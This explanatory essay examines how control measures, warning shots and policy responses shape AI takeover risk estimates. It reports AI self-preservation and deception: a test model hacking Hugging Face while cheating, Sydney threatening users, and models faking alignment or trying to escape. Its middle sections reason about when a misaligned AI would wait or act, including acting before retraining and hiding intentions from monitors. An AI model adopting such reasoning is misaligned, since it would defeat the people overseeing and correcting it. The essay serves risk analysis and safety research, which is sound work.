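# How control measures, warning shots and policy responses enter near-term estimates of AI takeover

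## What a takeover estimate measures and where safeguards enter it

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and humans cannot reverse it. AI researchers, company executives and forecasters have estimated the chance of this or of related disasters, in some cases for the coming decade. Most have roughly the same sequence in mind. Developers build a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. That system, or a group of such systems, becomes takeover-capable, meaning it would probably succeed if it tried to take over. It then tries, and nobody stops it. People can intervene at every stage, so an estimate of takeover risk is partly an estimate of what people will do. Forecasters who agree about the technology may still give very different estimates because they expect companies and governments to act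 differently.

### Takeover, extinction and "p(doom)"

The word "reverse" is central to the definition. Pfeiffer and Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, quote Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, on why recovery may be impossible: once AI systems are smart enough, and people have trusted them with enough control over data centres, factories and weapons, nobody can undo a loss of control. A failure that fell short of this occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The model was out of its developer's control for a time, but OpenAI could still disclose and investigate the episode.

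Takeover is also a different event from human extinction, so the probability of one cannot be used as the probability of the other. AI systems could take control and leave most people alive, and a terrorist could use an obedient AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

A much-quoted estimate from September 2026 shows why readers need to identify the outcome, time frame and AI systems an estimate covers. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that he called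 the risk from current models "low" in a follow-up post. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the most capable humans, arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

The two posts are consistent. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, and the post that gives it puts no number on takeover itself. If he thinks that nearly all the routes to extinction pass through a loss of control, his figure for takeover must be about as high or higher. The present level of risk is a separate quantity, and it can be close to zero while the ten-year figure is large, because the systems he fears do not exist yet. Anthropic's assessment of August 2026 also described a low risk, though International Business Times notes that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among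 its limitations the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale, so a finding about this year's models is weak evidence about those of 2030.

The popular shorthand "p(doom)" blurs these distinctions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has given a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). It is hard to say whether the two men disagree, because they describe different events and neither figure comes with a date. Hinton also calls such numbers wild guesses. The wording of a question can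 also change the answer. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but a 10% chance that humans losing control of advanced AI would cause such an outcome, even though that is only one of the ways AI advances could do so.

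### Conditional and all-things-considered estimates

A conditional estimate is a probability that holds only if a stated condition is met, such as an international agreement to slow down. An all-things-considered estimate already averages over every response the forecaster thinks possible. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, offered one of each in the same week, in words instead of numbers. Axios quotes him as expecting that "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence if people build it without more robust alignment. That is conditional, and it leaves open how likely people are to do so. To Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) we owe the other remark, that he sees "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Here he has folded in his view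 of what developers will actually do. (Christiano also kept takeover and death apart: if control goes, he wrote, "most people could die".)

The two kinds of estimate fit together by simple averaging. Writing A for an agreement:

P(takeover) = P(A) × P(takeover given A) + P(no A) × P(takeover given no A)

Suppose two forecasters both put the risk of AI takeover at 10%. The first thinks the risk is 10% whether or not governments reach an agreement. The second puts it at 18% without an agreement and 2% with one, and thinks an agreement is as likely as not, which averages to 10%. A minister who reads only the 10% figure cannot tell that the first forecaster thinks an agreement is useless, while the second thinks it might lower the risk by 16 percentage points.

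Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, argue that forecasts in general have this problem, because a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend building forecasts around conditional questions. The AI 2040 estimates are conditional, since they vary with the plan that developers and governments follow.

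The 16-point gap between the conditional estimates may reflect the circumstances that lead governments to sign an agreement, as well as the effect of signing it. Governments are more likely to sign if AI progress has been slow enough for diplomacy or if the danger has become obvious to everyone, and such a world may be safer or more dangerous for reasons unrelated to the agreement. The "no response" baseline is also unclear. A firm that wants to sell a reliable product will fix some kinds of misalignment without considering takeover, and a forecaster has to decide whether that counts as a response.

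Forecasts also influence what they forecast, a complication that Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in September 2026 after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and reports that the heads of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown. If such calls lead to action, pessimistic estimates will have helped reduce the risk and will therefore have been too high.

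### Four places where human action enters

The earliest safeguard is developer caution, a company's choice to delay, limit or stop training or deployment for safety. It affects whether a takeover-capable system exists within the forecast period and how much access it has. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the hacking incidents of summer 2026. She also reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time. A pause should lower a forecaster's estimate only to the extent that it delays dangerous systems or provides time that somebody uses to make them safer.

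Once a system is running, a takeover estimate has to consider whether an attempt would succeed. AI control refers to safeguards meant to prevent catastrophe even if the model is misaligned, such as restricted access and review of its actions. A large part of control is monitoring, in which people or other models check a model's actions or written reasoning for misbehaviour. Control can also lower the number of attempts, since a system that expects to fail may not try. Anthropic's *Risk Report* assesses misalignment and safeguards separately. It argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models, and that if such misalignment were present, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm. Someone who doubts the first claim may still accept the second. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the effectiveness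 of current measures is often uncertain and varies across time and applications.

Correction means noticing a misaligned system after deployment and stopping or repairing it before the harm is permanent. It overlaps with control. Anthropic lists "asynchronous" monitoring, which reviews activity afterwards, separately from measures that block an action outright, and such a review helps only if there is still time to act on it. The company also treats reversible and irreversible threats under separate claims. Kokotajlo's point about data centres, factories and weapons concerns when correction is no longer possible.

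The last place is a law or agreement that follows a warning shot: a visible AI failure, short of takeover, that could move people to reduce the risk of takeover. The Hugging Face hack is a candidate. Legislators introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 after OpenAI admitted the hack, CBS News reports, and by September the bill, which would let Congress switch off AI models that threaten the public, was advancing in the House of Representatives. How much a forecaster should expect from this kind of response depends on three quantities:

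relative reduction in risk = P(warning in time) × P(serious response given warning) × share of risk the response removes

A response comes "in time" if it falls within the response window, the time between the warning shot and the arrival of takeover-capable systems. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to being takeover-capable, and if it is fast, the window is likely to be short. A response is serious if it binds developers in practice, so a bill still before the House does not count. Even a strict law may remove only a small share of the risk, because a power to switch off models in one country does little about models elsewhere.

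### A worked example

The following numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a misaligned system attempts a takeover in the coming decade, and a 50% chance that an attempt succeeds if developers use no special control measures. The risk of takeover is then 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%. If AI control stops a third of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the risk falls to 10%. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance of a warning in time, a 40% chance that the warning leads to a serious response, and that such a response halves the remaining risk. On average, this reduces the remaining risk by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12%, from 10% to 8.8%.

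The 30% already accounts for the caution the forecaster expects from developers, and the 50% for any chance of correcting a deployed system in time, though neither safeguard is listed as a separate factor. Published estimates often list some safeguards as factors and include others only implicitly, in the probabilities.

The response term is small because it is the product of three middling numbers, and that product can never exceed its smallest factor. With a 0.4 chance of a serious response, even a certain warning and a law that removed all the risk would cut the total by only 40%, from 10% to 6%. Because AI control has already lowered the risk from 15% to 10%, the 12% reduction from the response term removes 1.2 percentage points instead of 1.8.

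### Counting a response twice, and treating the terms as independent

If a forecaster publishes the 8.8% as an all-things-considered estimate, it already allows for how governments will probably react to a warning shot. A reader who discounts it by another 12% for that reaction, to about 7.7%, is double counting. The discount applies to the 10%, which is the forecaster's estimate of the risk if nobody reacts. Quoting that 10% as a prediction of what will happen is also a mistake. Neither error matters much when the response term is 12%, but if the forecaster expected the response to remove half the risk, a reader who applied it twice would get half the intended figure.

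The other common error, which is harder to spot, is to multiply the terms as if they were independent. Good monitoring may prevent the failure that would have prompted a law. Suppose that the control measures in the example, by catching misbehaviour quietly inside the company, also halve the chance of a timely public warning from 0.6 to 0.3. The response term drops to 6% and the final risk is 9.4% instead of 8.8%. Without control, the chance of a warning would stay at 0.6 and the final risk would be 13.2%. Control is therefore still well worth having on these numbers, but its net benefit is 3.8 points rather than the 4.4 that simple multiplication gave. Control may also make a warning more likely, if the company monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds.

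The response formula contains a similar assumption, that the danger is equally great whether or not a warning comes. This seems doubtful, because a warning is more likely when AI develops gradually, and gradual development may be safer anyway. Suppose the 10% average risk in the example consists of a 6% risk in worlds that get a timely warning and a 16% risk in worlds that do not (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 16 = 10). The response then reduces only the 6% risk, and the total falls to about 9.3%. In general, the risk reduction given by the formula has to be multiplied by the risk in worlds with a warning, divided by the average risk. If worlds with warnings are more dangerous, because weak safeguards produce both accidents and takeovers, this correction raises the estimated value of a response.

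### Converting between horizons

Published estimates also run to different dates. Hubinger's covers a decade, while the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's, first drafted in 2021, runs to 2070. To compare such figures one might assume that the risk is the same every year. A 10% risk over 49 years then corresponds to about 0.2% a year, and over ten years to

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(10/49) ≈ 2.1%

The algebra is correct, but it assumes a constant yearly risk, which is a poor assumption for takeover. It suits events such as large earthquakes, which are about as likely this year as in thirty years. Takeover can happen only once systems capable of it exist, and much of the danger probably falls in the first years after they arrive, before people have either learned to make them safe or lost control of them. A better approximation for the ten-year figure is the chance that such systems arrive within ten years,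 multiplied by the chance of takeover if they do.

A hypothetical forecaster sees an 80% chance of arrival within 49 years and a 12.5% chance that takeover soon follows arrival, so the long-run risk is again 10%. The ten-year risk is a little over 6%, three times what the constant rate implies, if the forecaster puts the chance of arrival in the first decade at 50%, but just above 1% if that chance is 10%. Converting long-run risk to ten-year risk therefore depends on a forecast of AI progress, and these forecasts vary widely. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and note that some leaders of AI companies expected human-level systems within one to four years. These milestones differ from takeover capability, but both bear on when it might come.

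Scaling in the other direction also goes wrong. At a constant rate, Hubinger's 10% per decade becomes about 1% for the coming year, which is hard to reconcile with his judgement that current models pose a low risk. The same rate gives roughly 40% over 49 years, which assumes that the danger continues unchanged long after superintelligence arrives.

The choice of horizon also affects how much a delay lowers the estimate. If a company holds back a takeover-capable system until just after the ten years end, the ten-year estimate falls as much as if the company had made the system safe. But the 49-year estimate hardly changes unless somebody uses the extra time to reduce the risk.

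## Arguments over whether visible failures will come before a takeover

Governments can respond to a warning shot only if one occurs, so the response formula begins with the chance that a warning comes in time. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), experts disagree about whether people are likely to notice misaligned AI before it takes control. Some of the disagreement is about how AI systems will behave, but some arises because people use the same name for three different events.

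### Three events called warning shots

A failed takeover attempt would be the most dramatic visible failure. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, imagined a system about as capable as a very smart politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but takes over only North Korea before people stop it.

A misaligned system that a company already relies on might do serious real-world harm, such as embezzling money or killing someone in its way, without any plan to rule the world. Test misbehaviour is milder still, because developers or outside evaluators catch a model lying, cheating or trying to escape before it has hurt anyone. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* counts the Hugging Face hack as a warning shot. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recounts that the model attacked an actual company while trying to cheat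 on a test, so the hack began as test misbehaviour and became real-world harm.

A failed takeover would be hard to explain away, but it may never happen. Misbehaviour in tests is common and easy to dismiss. Most arguments that there will be no warning give reasons not to expect a failed takeover, and they apply much less to the other two kinds of visible failure.

### Hubinger, Kokotajlo and the uniformity of AI systems

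The online exchange *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, from the days when GPT-3 was a leading language model, shows how much can depend on the word. Evan Hubinger opened it by arguing that advanced AI systems will probably be very alike. Training a model costs far more than running it, so organisations will deploy many copies of one model. Rivals who train their own will imitate whatever worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Early systems will also help to build later ones and so pass on their alignment, good or bad. On this view nearly all systems are aligned or nearly all are misaligned, and misaligned ones could coordinate, wait, and turn on people simultaneously and irrecoverably. Hubinger therefore thought a warning shot for deceptive alignment unlikely. (A deceptively aligned model behaves well in order to hide its real aims.)

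A critic in the comments objected that this requires AI systems to jump suddenly, as a group, from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to carry out a coordinated betrayal. Kokotajlo defended Hubinger, arguing that taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would currently work are separate abilities that can each grow gradually. If systems learn to deceive and to judge their chances before they are able to take over, none will try until it is likely to succeed, and the first attempt anyone sees will be the successful one. He compared this to a mutiny, where discontent may build smoothly for months but the captain sees no failed attempts because the crew keeps quiet until it is strong enough.

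The critic agreed that a failed takeover might never precede a successful one, but did not think this mattered much. The critic had in mind something more like an AI that tricks a chief executive into handing over the company's money. The participants had different thresholds for what counts as a warning shot. Kokotajlo had assumed that someone would have to die or millions of dollars be lost, because he saw warning shots as events that alert people who have ignored weaker evidence. The critic would count anything that could produce a consensus among experts, including problems that developers catch in training. Hubinger wanted a deployed model to cause obvious harm, and said that studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory is different from having Chernobyl as an example.

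The disagreement was mainly about real-world harm, one of the three events. Everyone expected misbehaviour in tests, which Hubinger accepted uniformity does little to prevent, and nobody was counting on a failed takeover. Hubinger expected by default that deceptive systems would cause no real-world harm before it was too late, while the critic put the chance of a major, newsworthy case at 60%, assuming gradual progress and no earlier solution to the problem.

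This disagreement depends on whether an AI would gain from small crimes. Kokotajlo argued that an AI that swindled its employer would usually lose the money and be shut down, so a system with long-term aims has reason to hold off even on theft. The critic replied that, by the same reasoning, no human would deceive another until he could take over the world. Kokotajlo answered that humans cheat each other because they live in a slow-moving world of many independent actors, and he did not expect AI systems to live in such a world.

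I find the critic's point about humans persuasive against a general rule, but it leaves the degree of uniformity open.

The critic expected systems to share algorithms but differ in fine-tuning, the further training for a particular job, and saw no reason why misaligned systems should all have the same goals. Evaluators can test part of this by fine-tuning one model for a dozen different jobs and giving every version the same opportunity to cheat. If Hubinger's assumption is wrong, some versions will cheat, others will refuse, and some may report the cheating.

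### The case for expecting no clear warning

Kokotajlo's 2020 argument does not depend on AI systems being uniform. He argued that a warning could come only from a system strong enough to do frightening damage but too weak for its takeover attempt to succeed. He thought this range of capability was very narrow, and that a system within it would probably realise it was too weak and wait.

The width of the band matters less than how long AI takes to cross it. A band that takes two years to cross at one rate of progress takes about ten weeks at ten times that rate, so even a wide band offers little protection in a fast takeoff. If the band is wide and progress is slow, there should be a series of increasingly damaging incidents, caused by increasingly capable systems, from which people still recover.

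The claim that a system would know whether it could succeed at a takeover could be false even if the rest of the argument holds. Evaluators can ask models to predict whether they will complete long, difficult tasks, then compare the predictions with the results. Models that regularly overestimate their abilities on harmless tasks may well overestimate their chances of a takeover too, where they would have far less feedback to learn from.

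A reply to Kokotajlo's question, usually credited to Paul Christiano, disputed that the band is narrow. It may be narrow if a warning means seizing a country, but a system could kill many people, or scare everyone who hears about it, long before it could take over the world. Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He had counted only events that would change the minds of more than half of those who dismiss the risk, and he agreed that smaller failures could convince a tenth of them. He also agreed that a series of minor events might persuade most sceptics, and that this was more likely than a single shock.

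Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting the development of superintelligence, doubt that an AI disaster would serve as a clear warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they do not rule out a major disaster before superintelligence arrives, but call the matter hard to judge. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", they write, because humanity has essentially lost once a hostile one exists. Any disaster that people survive will therefore come from a much weaker AI, and people can draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might say that the danger had always been bad users, or that a more intelligent model would have seen through the terrorist's tricks.

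Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that danger does not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Its successors may try to escape a little more often and more competently, but by then people will be used to escape attempts.

The examples Yudkowsky and Soares give support only part of their prediction. They list models that cheated on coding problems, pretended to be aligned, tried to overwrite a successor and, in laboratory settings, tried to escape from their servers. These failures were visible and came before any takeover. The examples do show that misbehaviour in tests can be ambiguous, and Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity has mostly reacted to it with little concern. Their prediction would look wrong if a weak system failed in a way that worried experts and sceptical experts alike recognised as an early form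 of losing control.

### Why a misaligned system might act too early

The opposing case starts from the observation that the public sees the earliest attempt, which need not be a typical one. Suppose a takeover requires a capability of 100 on some scale. As AI improves, each of n misaligned systems acts when it believes it has reached 100, and their beliefs err independently with a standard deviation of 10. On average the first attempt comes when the real capability is

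100 − 10 × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. With three systems the first attempt comes at about 92, with a hundred at 75, and with a thousand at 68. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse: the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

The effect is weaker if the systems make similar errors. If 90% of the variance in their errors is shared, the first of a hundred systems to act does so at about 92, much as it would among three independent systems. The shared error might be overconfidence, which would make them all act too soon, but it might equally be timidity. Caution also weakens the effect. If every system waits until it believes it has reached 130, the most overconfident of a hundred independent systems acts at about 105 and probably wins. If safeguards block clumsy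 attempts without the public knowing, the first attempt the public hears about will come from a more capable system.

Evaluators can test whether some systems misjudge their chances of success. They can give models opportunities to break a rule for some gain, vary the strength of the monitoring, and see when the models try. Models that judge their chances well will break the rule only where the monitors would miss it. Repeated failed attempts would mean that at least some models judge their chances poorly.

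An AI system with uneven abilities is more likely to misjudge whether it can take over. It might be excellent at hacking but poor at predicting how armies and governments will react, and so get partway through a takeover before failing. This is less likely if systems become about equally good at everything a takeover requires, or learn to recognise their own weaknesses.

Even a system that judges its chances correctly may act early if it expects its developers to retrain or replace it. Let p be its chance of success now, q its chance if it waits, and s the chance that it survives the wait with its aims intact. If it cares only about eventual success, and a failed attempt ends its prospects, it does better to act now when

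p > s × q

A system that expects to survive and eventually win waits until success is nearly certain. If waiting would raise its chance of success to 90%, but it has only a 10% chance of surviving until then, its overall chance of winning by waiting is 9%. An immediate attempt with a 10% chance of success is then worthwhile, even though nine in ten such attempts would fail, and those failures may be visible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a related security dilemma, in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand while the AI anticipates that they may try to shut it down.

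Hubinger answered that the replacement will probably have similar aims, so the system loses little by waiting. If there is an 80% chance that a successor carries on with the same project, the effective value of s rises from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82, and the threshold climbs back to about 74%. The retraining argument therefore depends on differences between one generation of models and the next, and on a model caring about what happens after it is replaced. Researchers could check this by telling a model, in a test, that its developers will soon change its aims. If it misbehaves as often as it does without being told, retraining pressure is not producing early attempts, at least in that model.

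Developers may also find the problem before a system makes a mistake. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects a clear sign before it is too late. If none appeared, he thinks the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right kinds of measurement. Cotra is less sure that people could use some AI systems to keep others in check, because powerful misaligned systems might coordinate against human control. Narayanan's view assumes that good tests can expose a model that is trying to look harmless. It would be weakened if ordinary use repeatedly revealed serious misbehaviour that thorough testing had missed. A lack of warning signs could mean that the systems are safe, that misaligned systems are waiting to act, or that the tests are poor.

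### When developers remove the failures they can see

The reply usually credited to Christiano combines the two cases. On this view, there will be plenty of visible failures, with AI employees embezzling funds, AI assistants threatening and manipulating their users, and AI soldiers deserting. Most people will then see a serious problem, and many will work on it, if only because unreliable AI is hard to sell. But developers may gradually stamp out these failures until the only ones left come from treacherous AIs that are patient enough to hide their intentions. The early failures would then serve as a warning only if people inferred from the problems they had fixed that a hidden one remained.

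A fall in visible incidents could be misleading. Suppose there are 100 misaligned systems, of which 90 misbehave impulsively and 10 wait. Each round of testing removes 90% of the impulsive systems and 5% of the patient ones. After two rounds, about one impulsive system and nine patient ones remain. Visible incidents have fallen by 99%, but the number of systems that might attempt a well-timed takeover has fallen by only about 10%. This apparent success could make governments and companies complacent, a danger that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also raises.

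The calculation assumes that developers train away visible misbehaviour without changing the aims behind it. If they correct those aims instead, the patient systems should disappear along with the impulsive ones. Researchers can look for the difference by training a model against some kinds of misbehaviour and testing it on others held out of training. If the held-out kinds decline as fast as the trained ones, the pessimistic version of the argument is probably wrong for that model. If they barely decline, a falling incident count is weak evidence about takeover risk.

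### Gwern's objection

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks the debate rests on a faulty concept. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People say they will take a risk seriously once an event convinces them of it, which is circular. Past events have evidently failed to convince them, so they don't count those events as warning shots and keep waiting for one.

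Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users. The threats were funny because Sydney could not carry them out. Microsoft patched the behaviour and people made memes about it. Gwern compares this to a small child who coldly threatens to kill someone. Adults laugh because children reliably grow into moral adults, but nobody can promise that about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes such threats from an early chatbot as misalignment, but leaves open whether they foreshadow worse behaviour.

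The objection is a good one against definitions of a warning shot by its effect, such as Kokotajlo's from 2020, which sets the bar at half the sceptics. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* similarly defines a convincing warning shot as one that leaves more than half of policymakers wanting to stop AI development. Such definitions also make double counting easy. If there is a 60% chance of a serious visible failure and a 40% chance that people respond to it, the chance of a warning shot, defined by its effect, is already 24%. A forecaster who multiplies by the 40% again counts the response twice and gets 9.6%.

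People can avoid the circularity by describing the event without mentioning its effect, for instance as a deployed model stealing at least a million dollars and concealing the theft. Gwern calls an event a warning shot only if nothing bad happens, and otherwise calls it a disaster. Hubinger required obvious harm, so no event could meet both definitions.

Sceptics who name the event in advance can also prove Gwern wrong by changing their minds when it happens, but they may still demand too much evidence. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* mentions a researcher who, when asked what evidence would be enough, said an AI would have to take control of a data centre. The post adds that it would probably be too late by then.

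## Arguments and precedents on whether a warning would be acted on

A warning that comes in time lowers the risk of takeover only if people act on it and their actions address takeover rather than some other danger. The response formula represents these conditions as the chance of a serious response and the share of risk it removes. The worked example set them at 0.4 and 0.5 for illustration. Better estimates have to rest on how governments behaved after past disasters, and people who have tried to make them disagree about which disasters resemble an AI failure.

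### Eight criteria for an effective warning

In August 2026 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a framework for predicting whether a given kind of event would lead to effective action. Yudkowsky and Soares also work at MIRI, and the team wants a halt to the development of more capable general AI.

Under the framework, an event has to be likely, and it has to be timely enough that people can still prevent the catastrophe. It should be visceral enough to make an impression. It should also be sudden, because people get used to harms that build up slowly, and unexpected, because an event that everyone predicted gives nobody a reason to reconsider. People must attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible. It must produce backlash, meaning hostility to further AI development. Finally, a response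 must be available in the form of a worked-out policy with well-placed advocates, because governments in a crisis tend to adopt whatever is ready and looks easy.

Likelihood and timeliness together make up the first factor of the response formula, the chance of a warning in time. The other six conditions mostly determine whether a serious response follows. If each had an 80% chance of being met, and they were independent, all six would be met only 26% of the time. They are surely not independent, since a visceral event is also more likely to produce backlash, so the chance of meeting all six would be between 26% and 80%. Some sensible policies don't need a warning shot. Governments and companies repaired the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread dates in the year 2000, before it caused a disaster.

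The demand for surprise seems to conflict with Elmore (2025), *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, which argues that an event moves people only if they already know what it would mean. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, cites her own reaction to ChatGPT. She had long thought about what it would imply if a computer could converse like a person, so when one did, she changed careers within months. The two views are compatible if people know what an event would mean but do not expect it to happen. That combination is probably rare among the general public, which is Elmore's reason for educating people beforehand.

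### An AI-assisted pandemic

The MIRI team thinks somebody will plausibly use AI to make a pathogen. AI systems have already made more people capable of this work, safeguards are imperfect, and nobody can reliably safeguard a model whose weights are public. The resulting pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. It is less clear whether it would be timely, because a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI companies carried on at nearly the same pace.

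The case fails because an outbreak would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19 and have not settled where the 1918 influenza began. Even if investigators traced a pathogen to a particular person, they would have to show that AI had made a real difference, and the pathogen might carry no sign of AI's help. The AI developer's records might help, but only if the company had kept the conversation, connected it with the outbreak and chosen to cooperate. A careful attacker would split the work across several accounts and models, or use a model that nobody monitors.

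It also fails on backlash, because doctors and officials would use AI to fight the pandemic, which would strengthen the case for developing it faster. Policies are available, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and disinfecting indoor air with ultraviolet light, but they target pandemics and would do little against an AI system that took control by other means.

Even when a misaligned AI kills people, it may be hard to trace the deaths to it. Elmore imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and kills the patients after deciding that their deaths would minimize costs and suffering. Hospitals report the deaths separately and blame a power cut or a bad update, and lawyers offer explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest. The scenario may overstate how hard it is to trace simple failures.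 When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in July 2024, engineers identified the cause within hours. A misaligned AI could be harder to identify as the cause, however, because it might try to conceal its role.

### A cyberattack on infrastructure

An attack on infrastructure easily passes the likelihood test, because several have already happened. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the southeastern United States, and demanded a ransom. The company shut the pipeline down and paid $4.4 million. Drivers queued for fuel, prices jumped and the White House got involved, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's control systems. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated but left little lasting impression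 outside the security profession, so the MIRI team concludes that disruption to daily life matters more than technical severity. Such an attack would probably also be timely, because AI systems that can help with hacking are already widespread.

Attribution is easier for AI incidents than for a pandemic. In 2025 Anthropic detected and partly disrupted a hacking campaign in which its own model had done most of the work. After a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, the speed of the code changes revealed the use of AI. Some cases will still be doubtful. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and by August nobody had confirmed whether AI contributed.

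The weak points are surprise and backlash. Experts have predicted such attacks for years and films have portrayed them, so only unusual damage or an unusually capable AI would shock anyone. An attack may be sudden, but people may get used to attacks if they worsen gradually. As for backlash, Anthropic responded to the 2025 campaign by saying that the abilities attackers had exploited are also crucial for defence. If a hostile state were behind the attack, people would blame that state. The team acknowledges that hostility to AI could grow if attacks continued and AI-aided defence visibly failed to stop them.

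A policy was available after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and within three weeks the US Transportation Security Administration ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to the government. The order was quick and binding, but it dealt with pipeline security and would have done the same if AI had written the malicious code.

Policymakers may act without an actual attack. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, says in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with extraordinary hacking abilities, changed minds in Washington while it was still unreleased. He had long expected that a vivid enough demonstration of the danger would make officials act, but he fears they will panic and regulate too harshly.

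Both of these cases involve people misusing AI, so their poor results apply only partly to misaligned AI. If a company's own model escapes during a test, there is no terrorist or foreign state to blame, and the company's records may show what happened. The MIRI team lists such escapes and near misses among the warnings that still need study, so it has not yet used its framework to judge the kind of event most relevant to takeover.

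### Soares's argument from COVID-19

The best-known argument that governments would waste a warning is based on what they did after COVID-19, which the MIRI team estimates caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) recalled that in early 2021 he had urged people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice, in particular on a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought a ban should have been easy because few scientists do this work, it is often publicly funded, and no large industry depends on it. AI is harder to restrict because companies stand to make enormous profits from it and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He reasoned that if governments would not ban gain-of-function research after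 a pandemic had killed millions, they would not act on AI after a warning shot.

By October 2022 Soares thought advocates had achieved "approximately nothing". A commenter added that $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had dropped out of the American spending bill that became the Inflation Reduction Act. The record has improved slightly since then. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that by 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, but that it continued largely unrestricted worldwide.

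Kokotajlo replied that COVID-19 is only one example and that governments can fail at an easy task yet succeed at a harder one. He suggested keeping perhaps a 10% hope that governments would act sanely on AI, and asked for precedents. Other commenters offered the ban on ozone-damaging chemicals, the destruction of most chemical weapons, and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. One recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Ozone-damaging chemicals had good substitutes and chemical weapons are not very effective in modern war, whereas companies and governments want advanced AI very much.

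Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample to Sandberg's rule, since many states wanted them and few got them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb and could put pressure on their allies, and uranium and centrifuges were hard to obtain. The supply of advanced AI chips is also concentrated, which might allow similar control, although better software can make the same chips more dangerous.

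COVID-19 is also a flawed test of how governments respond to a clear warning. Nobody has established that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic, so as a warning about that research it fails the MIRI team's attribution criterion. The framework would therefore predict the lack of a ban, which is weaker evidence of how governments would respond to an AI failure with a known cause. Soares's argument is stronger as evidence about what advocates can achieve. One defender of his post read it as showing that people who cared about the issue tried and failed to make governments perform better than usual, at the most favourable moment they were likely to get.

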